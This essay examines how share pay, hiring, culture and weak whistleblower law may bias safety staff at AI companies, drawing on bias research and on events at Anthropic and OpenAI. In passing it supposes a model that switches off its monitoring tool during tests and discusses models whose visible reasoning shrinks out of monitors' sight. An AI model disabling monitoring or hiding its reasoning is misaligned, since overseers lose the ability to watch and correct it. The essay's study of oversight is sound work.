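*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on whether conflicts of interest bias judgement. In the first, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm read five ambiguous accounting cases, though nine later withdrew their answers. The researchers told half of them to imagine that the company under review had hired them, and the other half to imagine that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. This difference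 appeared even though the auditors had reasons to be cautious: they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an auditor that closed after a criminal conviction, and several were anxious about how its fate reflected on them.

The second experiment put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller negotiating over a fictional company and an agent advising each. After giving public advice, each agent also wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors. They therefore had no reason to exaggerate in private, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

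The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but they had valued the company at $4.2 million less than the experts did. In the third experiment, agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Of all the agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

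These experiments are good evidence that working for one side can change what people sincerely believe, but weaker evidence about the effect of owning shares. In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others depended on the client for a bonus. The type of pay had no significant effect on their private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, even though the only money that depended on their valuation was a reward for accuracy.

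The lack of an effect could reflect the tiny sums involved, and with fewer than 20 agents on each type of pay, the study might have missed a moderate effect. I would not conclude that $10 million in shares has no influence. But the study suggests that replacing a tester's shares with a higher salary might leave much of her bias in place, because she would still work for the company. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for how professionals become compromised without noticing.

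Research on doctors raises the possibility that even very small benefits influence decisions. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar, Tseng and colleagues, 2016) compared records of meals that drug companies bought for doctors with those doctors' prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It covered 279,669 doctors and four promoted drugs. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*, the odds that doctors who had received a single meal would choose the promoted drug over its alternatives were 1.18 times those of other doctors for a cholesterol drug, 1.52 and 1.70 times for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 times for an antidepressant.

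An odds ratio can make a small change look large. If doctors who had no meal chose the antidepressant for 2% of patients, an odds ratio of 2.18 would imply that doctors who had a meal chose it for about 4%. England and Daud (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications*, describe the absolute increase as relatively small.

This study also shows only a correlation, as DeJong and colleagues stress. Sales representatives may buy lunch for doctors who already favour their drugs, and a doctor who attends a lunch also hears a sales pitch, so the information could matter more than the food. A later paper, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, compared 102,590 doctors, matching those who received payments in 2016 with similar doctors who did not. The paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insulin claims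 in 2017, but their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the other group's since 2016, so most of the gap already existed in the year of the payments. Payments made early in 2016 or in previous years could have caused some of that gap, but it would also appear if companies mainly paid doctors who were already good customers.

### Screening for people who would give up the money

Dario Amodei is reportedly concerned that financial incentives at his company, Anthropic, could make it harder to retain employees who are genuinely committed to its mission (Fortune China, 2026, citing Axios). This worry is mainly about who joins and who stays, since the shares could attract people who care little about safety or make committed employees rich enough to leave.

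Interviewers at Anthropic reportedly ask candidates how they would react if the company gave up on AI because of the dangers, making its shares worthless. One anonymous candidate wrote online that they had answered honestly, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". Nobody has verified the account, but the answer shows a problem with the question. The company mostly needs to know whether candidates would support the decision, and a person can support it while being unhappy about losing a fortune.

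Candidates also have good reason to prepare the answer they think the company wants. Fortune (2026) reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for the hiring process. Even a sincere answer comes from someone who doesn't yet own the shares. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments greatly underestimated their bias after it had affected them, and I doubt that candidates can predict their own bias years in advance.

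### Pledges and the freedom to leave

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, according to The Free Press Journal. Mint reports that employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge to donate up to half of their vested shares, and that Anthropic adds three shares for each one they pledge. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one.

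A pledge to donate shares reduces how much a founder personally gains from a higher share price. With 235 million shares at $83, a founder who gives away 80% keeps about $3.9 billion of $19.5 billion. The founder still has a reason to want a high price, because the donated shares are then worth more to charity. For someone who is already very rich, that may be the stronger motive. An early employee who pledges 1,000 shares directs 4,000 to charity after the match, so each $1 increase in the share price adds $4,000 to the donation. She could sincerely believe that delaying a launch would mean fewer lives saved, because she would have less to give. A pledge is stronger evidence that greed isn't driving someone's decisions than that the share price doesn't influence them.

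Some people have accepted large financial losses to leave or speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected to lose his shares, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had vested. These cases show that share pay doesn't always stop people from leaving or speaking, but we can't tell from them how many colleagues stayed or kept quiet for the money.

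Wealth might also make staff more independent. An employee with $5 million in the bank can afford to be dismissed, unlike most whistleblowers in other industries. Anthropic's earliest employees should be the most independent, since they have had the longest time to vest and probably have the most to sell. However, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* quotes Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, as saying that very few people had left the company and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. He spoke on the day of the listing, before most staff had been able to sell much. We would also expect low turnover if people liked working there.

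No study appears to have measured any of these effects among the staff of AI companies, though the companies have the data to do so. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, so testers hired shortly before and after one of the increases may have had similar opinions but very different gains on their shares. The company could ask both groups to judge the same test results without telling them which model produced them. If the testers with larger gains were consistently more lenient, their shares would probably be biasing their judgement.

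Outsiders could compare when staff resign or speak publicly with when they can sell their shares. Vesting dates and sale windows follow a schedule that has little to do with how dangerous the latest model is. If resignations and public criticism increased soon after staff could sell another 35% of their holdings, it would suggest that some of them had held the same concerns for months and were waiting for the money.

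## How hiring and workplace culture change what safety staff believe

If worried employees resign once they can sell their shares, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Turnover and growth can shift a workforce's views a lot, so it helps to estimate that effect before looking for changes in individuals' views.

### How a group's views shift when nobody's do

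The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations become more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose goals appeal to them, those organisations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and recruits who don't fit tend to leave. He thought the original goals came from the founder, and that a very uniform organisation might fail to adapt when circumstances changed.

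Suppose half of a company's 100 staff are very worried about AI. Each year 15% of the worried staff and 5% of the others leave. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and one in five replacements is very worried. The numbers below are averages, so they include fractions of people.

| Year | Worried at start | Worried leavers | Other leavers | Worried recruits | Worried at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
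| 1 | 50 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 39.7 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 35.6 |

After three years, about 36 people are very worried, though no one has changed their mind. If W people are worried at the start of a year, 0.87W + 1 are worried at the end, so the number would eventually settle at about 8. Hiring and leaving matter about equally. After three years, there would be 43 worried staff if half of the recruits were worried, or 42 if everyone left at the same rate of 10%.

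Growth can have a larger effect than either. If the company instead tripled to 300 people in one year, with the same kind of recruits and no departures, it would have 90 worried staff. That is 40 more than before, but their share of the workforce would have fallen from 50% to 30%.

The overall departure rate in the example is realistic. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports May 2025 research by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. That is equivalent to about 11% of recruits leaving Anthropic each year and 18% leaving OpenAI. But the example depends on worried staff leaving faster than others, and retention figures can't show whether they do.

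Some of those who left also went to a competitor. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic was growing fast and would have attracted people anyway, but Jacob Coxon, who made the move, said he joined partly because of its reputation for safety. If many others moved for the same reason, average concern about safety rose among Anthropic's staff and fell among OpenAI's, without changing across the two companies combined.

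Amodei tries to use this kind of attraction to influence competitors. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, candidates can influence a company by refusing to work for it.

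Anthropic's early staff were unusually worried about AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of them came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. People from the safety community can no longer be a majority, because even the entire AI safety field of 2025 would make up only about a fifth of Anthropic's employees. Recruits from elsewhere may be just as worried, and the company's reputation gives worried people a reason to apply.

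Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, and that "we remain true to our vision". That answer leaves open whether recruits share the company's aims. Staff motives were somewhat mixed even early on. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a lunch when the office held about forty people. Someone remarked that they were all there because of existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and after an awkward pause the conversation moved on.

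Hiring also selects for beliefs other than worry. A person who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is unlikely to apply to a company trying to build it. The worried people who do apply mostly think the work is dangerous and that this company should do it anyway. A poll about the danger alone would not measure the second belief, which the company depends on.

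### How work can change a person's mind

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased toward the conclusion a person wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people need reasons that would persuade a neutral observer before they can believe what they want, so they search their memory for convenient facts and examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. In one of her earlier experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than other women did, while men's consumption made no such difference.

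On this account, Ines, the tester from the earlier examples, could not explain away an obvious danger. If the new model switched off its monitoring tool in half of her tests, she would have to report a serious problem. If it did so in one test out of 500, she could suspect an oddly worded instruction or an unrealistic test, and she might be right. But if she searched much harder for an innocent explanation than she would have if a competitor's model had produced the same result, that would suggest motivated reasoning.

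For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American corporations. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". The managers kept their private moral views but learned to set them aside at work, where advancement depended on their superiors' trust and moral objections made colleagues uncomfortable. At first this is constraint, since the managers still hold the views they aren't acting on. It can become selection if the company promotes those who find it easiest to set their views aside, and belief change if a manager ignores a question for so long that it stops occurring to her.

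Unlike in Jackall's corporations, staff at Anthropic discuss moral objections to their work all the time. Anthropic advertises a "truth-seeking environment" in its prospectus, and Vendrov, who held a junior job there in 2022 and 2023, remembers its leaders as very responsive to criticism. He still came to distrust his own doubts. He thought the company was pursuing dull commercial uses, such as automating customer support, and he couldn't see how its alignment research would work for more powerful models. But his colleagues were brilliant and, as he puts it, "I can't win any of the arguments", so he decided to be more open-minded and work harder. When he complained that he couldn't work on the projects he believed in, his manager suggested working longer hours to fit them in.

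He resigned in April 2023, before his equity vested. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* notes that he had not thought about the equity while he worked there, so money can't explain why he deferred to his colleagues. Losing arguments to well-informed people is often a good reason to become less confident, and he may have been wrong about the research. But people who have defended a strategy many times usually out-argue a newcomer, even when the strategy is unsound. He warns that his account is one person's memory of a short period, weighted toward the emotional moments.

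*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes belief change more directly. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before he published the letter in November 2026. He believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic people, and that their altruism makes compromises on safety easier to justify. If they think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have a moral reason to keep it ahead. The company was at first unsure whether it should try to make models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable.

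Zarkesh called the culture a hive mind while he still worked there, but he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. Leaving also creates motives, because a person who has given up a good job wants to have been right. Zarkesh spent the following months talking to people outside the company, many of whom presumably thought he was right. Mrinank Sharma had already seen the conflict between values and actions "within myself", as well as in the company, when he wrote his farewell note, which is quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

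NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports that former Anthropic employees found it hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk. Since the company's view is that the risk is serious, this pressure would make staff more worried, or at least make them sound more worried.

### Bankers reminded of their jobs

These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to leave and write or talk about it. A study of bankers used random assignment, so it can separate the influence of a workplace from the kind of people who join it. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) studied 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for 11.5 years on average. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group about their jobs and the rest about their leisure activities.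 Everyone then tossed coins in private and reported the results, which could earn them up to $200 (Chicago Booth Review, 2015).

Honest bankers would report winning about 50% of their tosses. Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6%, and bankers who had answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If all of the excess wins were losses reported as wins, the first group lied about roughly 3% of their losing tosses and the second about 16%.

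The bankers were randomly assigned their questions, so the kind of person who goes into banking can't explain the difference. Maréchal told Inverse that the bankers who had not been thinking about work showed no significant cheating, which suggests that they "are not particularly dishonest". A few questions about their jobs can hardly have changed their moral convictions. More plausibly, they had one standard for work and another for the rest of life, much as Jackall's managers did.

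That interpretation is disputed. Stöckl (2015) argues in *Dishonest or professional behavior?* that the bankers may have been behaving as their profession requires, and that the experiment can't cleanly separate this from a corrupt culture. In *Many faces of bankers' identity*, Vranka and Houdek (2015) criticise the experiment's method. For example, questions about a bank job might make people think about money or the stereotype of the greedy banker, and either could encourage cheating even if their workplace was honest.

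Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the test with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia. Reminding them of their jobs had no significant effect on their honesty. The Asian sample was nearly five times as large as the original, so it should have revealed an effect of the original size. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. The original team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in.

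The two studies are compatible if some banks have worse cultures than others, which is how Rahwan and Fasolo interpret them. AI companies may differ just as much. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks but felt locked in a race. Researchers could run a similar experiment at AI companies, although the first company to allow it would probably be one that expected to do well. They could randomly assign safety staff to answer questions about either their employer or their hobbies, then ask both groups to judge the same ambiguous test result.

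### Do views about the danger follow the companies' incentives?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, claims that the incentives of frontier AI companies have largely shaped the AI safety field's beliefs about how hard alignment is and whether anyone is on track to build superintelligence safely. He attributes this to these companies employing more than half of the field, weighted by talent. He thinks it might have been better if several established fields had each studied the problem in their own way, even with worse tools, because a single commercial incentive could not have swayed them all so easily.

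This argument depends largely on how much weight company researchers are given. The three largest companies employ only about 14% of technical safety researchers, according to the LessWrong count. Company researchers might still shape the views of everyone else if they have the best access to new models and write the most influential papers. Habryka presents the claim as his own impression and doesn't measure anyone's beliefs.

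Some senior safety researchers at Anthropic are publicly alarmed about AI, which would be surprising if the companies' incentives made safety staff complacent. When Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed him. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, Hubinger considers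 the immediate risk from current models low but worries about what they could lead to.

For comparison, a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that the second figure is close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger is one person answering four years later about the next ten years, and the survey polled machine-learning researchers in general. Testing Habryka's claim requires asking safety staff at the companies and safety researchers elsewhere the same questions in the same month.

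Marks's remark about seniority is evidence against the idea that rewards make people complacent, since senior staff usually have the most to lose if the company slows down. But the remark is only his impression, and the pattern could have other explanations. Senior staff see unreleased models, and many of them joined when Anthropic hired mainly from the safety community. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers play down their fears to the press to "sound sensible". If so, incentives affect what they say more than what they believe.

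Still, staff beliefs about how dangerous AI is may be the wrong ones to test at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks were repeating the company's view, though more bluntly than the company might have put it. Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. VandeHei and Allen, who spoke with dozens of people inside the companies over several months, take the fear seriously. But even people who sincerely fear AI can treat that fear as a reason to keep building it.

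Suppose Ines thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 15% if her company stays ahead and 20% if a competitor overtakes it. She can say in public that AI may kill everyone and still conclude that she should help her company go faster. If she lowered her estimate for the competitor to 14%, the same work would, by her own estimates, make a catastrophe more likely, though she would be about as worried about AI as before. Her conclusion depends on a small difference between two estimates that are very hard to make, which is where motivated reasoning is most likely to affect it.

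Zarkesh describes this kind of bias. Anthropic justifies advancing frontier AI partly by its distrust of everyone else who might lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting them. He worries that this distrust also makes cooperation harder. If the companies could reduce the risk to 5% by slowing down together, Ines's comparison of 15% with 20% would leave out the best option, perhaps because she assumes the competitor would cheat.

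Stating a danger while continuing the work is therefore poor evidence of whether staff judge independently. It shows that they have not persuaded themselves that AI is safe, but their judgement of their own company could still be captured. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is better evidence of independence than his 10% figure, because it reflects badly on his employer and he made it shortly before a stock market listing. It would be more informative to ask staff in advance which test results or changes in a competitor's behaviour would lead them to conclude that Anthropic should stop. If someone sets a more demanding condition each time a model meets the previous one, they are probably reasoning toward a conclusion they already hold.

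Outside the companies, many people now openly reject Anthropic's view of itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement the day before the listing that accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The companies don't control the whole field's opinion, but we would also expect insiders to trust the company and outsiders not to if people's views depended partly on where they worked.

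### Whether safety culture costs the companies anything

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on LessWrong, goes further. He thinks that safety teams, policies and ideals at frontier AI companies are shallow habits covering an organisation that seeks power. These habits influence what the company does when following them requires little sacrifice, but in any serious conflict with its power they will be "bent or discarded every time". He thinks staff, and perhaps executives, sincerely believe that they are acting responsibly, because their beliefs about what is responsible change to fit whatever the company does. In his account, people who can't adjust their beliefs in this way resign or lose their jobs.

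The claim about individuals is hard to refute because Ruthenis can say that employees who stay and approve have adjusted, and that the company has discarded those who leave. Hubinger and Marks don't fit either description very well, since they stayed and publicly contradicted any suggestion that the problem was under control. Someone who replied to Ruthenis similarly argued that a person can disagree with a company's decisions and do good safety work there without inventing a justification for those decisions, and that people who can't do that should work somewhere else.

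Ruthenis's claim about companies is easier to test, because it predicts that they will abandon safety measures that start to hurt their business. He cites OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause also fits the prediction. When he made the argument earlier in 2026, he could think of almost nothing an AI company had done for safety that meaningfully hurt its own interests. But Zarkesh, who doubts that Anthropic has been good for the world, now credits it with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving models to safety.

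Zarkesh's examples are evidence against the claim that companies always discard safety, though Ruthenis could answer that the summer's break-ins had made caution unusually good for a company's reputation. The examples also differ in how much the companies had to give up. The same reply to Ruthenis argues that the teams who build models greatly resent a safety review that delays a release, but mind much less if safety researchers take 5% of the company's computing power. Safety staff can therefore get a lot by asking for resources instead of time. Another commenter objected that a safety team that never slows a release mainly provides good publicity.

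Both may be right, because research that a company pays for out of goodwill or vanity can still be useful. But Ines wants the launch delayed by two months, and her company could refuse even if it gave her team all the computing power it asked for.

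## What happens to staff who speak out

If the company refuses to delay the launch, Ines could take her test results to its directors, a regulator, an outside researcher or a journalist. Her employer has several ways to discourage her. The confidentiality terms in her contract may be broad enough to cover the test results. When she leaves, the company may ask her to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it that can cover even opinions based entirely on public information. If confidential information appears in the press, the company can search for the person who leaked it. It can also dismiss her, usually without explanation, because most American employers may dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid.

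Companies need some of these powers. A competitor could copy an unreleased design, and publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help criminals. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding a danger.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose even their vested shares.

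Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which put his vested shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values those shares at nearly $2 million.

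The news site Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never used it. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise.

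Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat could still have worked, since the company had no reason to punish people who signed and kept quiet. The agreements also made former staff's silence misleading. Before May 2024, an observer could reasonably have taken it as a sign that they had little to complain about, with no way of knowing that many of them had promised not to criticize the company.

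In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms, let staff report dangers anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and allow open criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names.

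OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline run by the company does little for an employee who thinks the company's leaders are the problem. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

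### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside.

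The three had been arguing that OpenAI should keep its models' reasoning visible. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read this "chain of thought" to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less. During the summer, Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't see. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also says that he had permission to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

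On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but the company started looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what happened next. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete themselves. A week later, the company summoned all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies that he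 was the source.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives the reasons each researcher says they heard for being fired. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, defend their conduct in more detail in an open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer |
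|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

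All three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI rejects this. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter discussed, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the researchers had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem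 with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

There is no public evidence that the researchers leaked anything or that OpenAI fired them for their views. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with outside evaluators. But OpenAI had been looking for a leaker since September, so the timing is also consistent with an ordinary leak investigation.

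OpenAI can point out that it let the researchers argue their case for months and gave Korbak the job of working with METR. Firing three well-known critics was also a poor way to silence them, since it gave them a much larger audience. But OpenAI's public agreement with their recommendations is weak evidence that it welcomed their efforts inside the company, because agreeing was easy once they had left.

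Both sides could also be partly right. Anyone looking for a leaker would start with the people who talk to outsiders most, and some safety staff do that as part of their job. OpenAI could sincerely believe it punished only rule-breaking, even though the staff who worked hardest for outside scrutiny were the most likely to be suspected. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing that the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

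The missing messages might have proved either side right, but OpenAI could still help settle the question by publishing its rules on Signal and outside contacts as they stood in August. It would also help to know what happened to the others investigators called in, and whether product staff who used disappearing messages kept their jobs.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had earlier received an official warning for sending the directors a memo about weak security, as *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in early 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which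 she denies.

These cases justify some suspicion, but they don't establish a policy of retaliation. People fired for real misconduct would also have reason to say they were fired for their opinions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many equally outspoken employees kept their jobs.

### Employees who expose fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives a better idea of how often employers punish people who speak out. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees who were publicly named, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

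That figure covers a few dozen people at most and relies heavily on their own accounts. It also leaves out employees whose managers listened and quietly fixed the problem, since those cases would never have become public scandals. Ines therefore can't use it to estimate how likely she is to suffer if she sends her manager a memo, but it should worry her if she is thinking of taking the results to a newspaper.

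The study also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and US law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the prospect of a financial reward leads more people to come forward despite the risks.

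### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. These laws help an accountant who finds false entries more than they help Ines, because releasing a model that sometimes switches off its monitoring tool may not be illegal. Sayidali and colleagues explain that one federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, but only for government employees. They add that state laws generally require a report to concern a violation of law, and single out New York as an exception.

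The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law, also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic's listing, one of its testers could rely on this law if she reasonably believed that the company had misled investors about the safety of its models. The law would not protect her if the company had described a model's danger honestly and released the model anyway.

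The courts may also decide that more dangerous conduct by AI companies is illegal. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the suit accuses the company of violating consumer protection laws and creating a public nuisance. If the suit succeeds, employees who warn about a similarly unsafe test will have a stronger argument that they are reporting illegal conduct.

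California's SB 53, a law for frontier AI companies in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a violation of the law or a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Ines would qualify, but a contractor or a product engineer who noticed the same problem would not.

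SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority to act on them. Ines would lose this protection if she went to a journalist or an outside evaluator instead. Any concerns that Korbak or Balesni raised with METR would also fall outside this part of the law, although those they raised with their managers might qualify.

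The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection. It would cover staff at AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal had happened and far fewer than 50 people were at risk. Employees who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if their belief had been reasonable. Companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

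The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill covers contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a version offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill offers no reward for reporting, which may limit its effect on staff with large unvested holdings, given what Dyck and colleagues found in health care.

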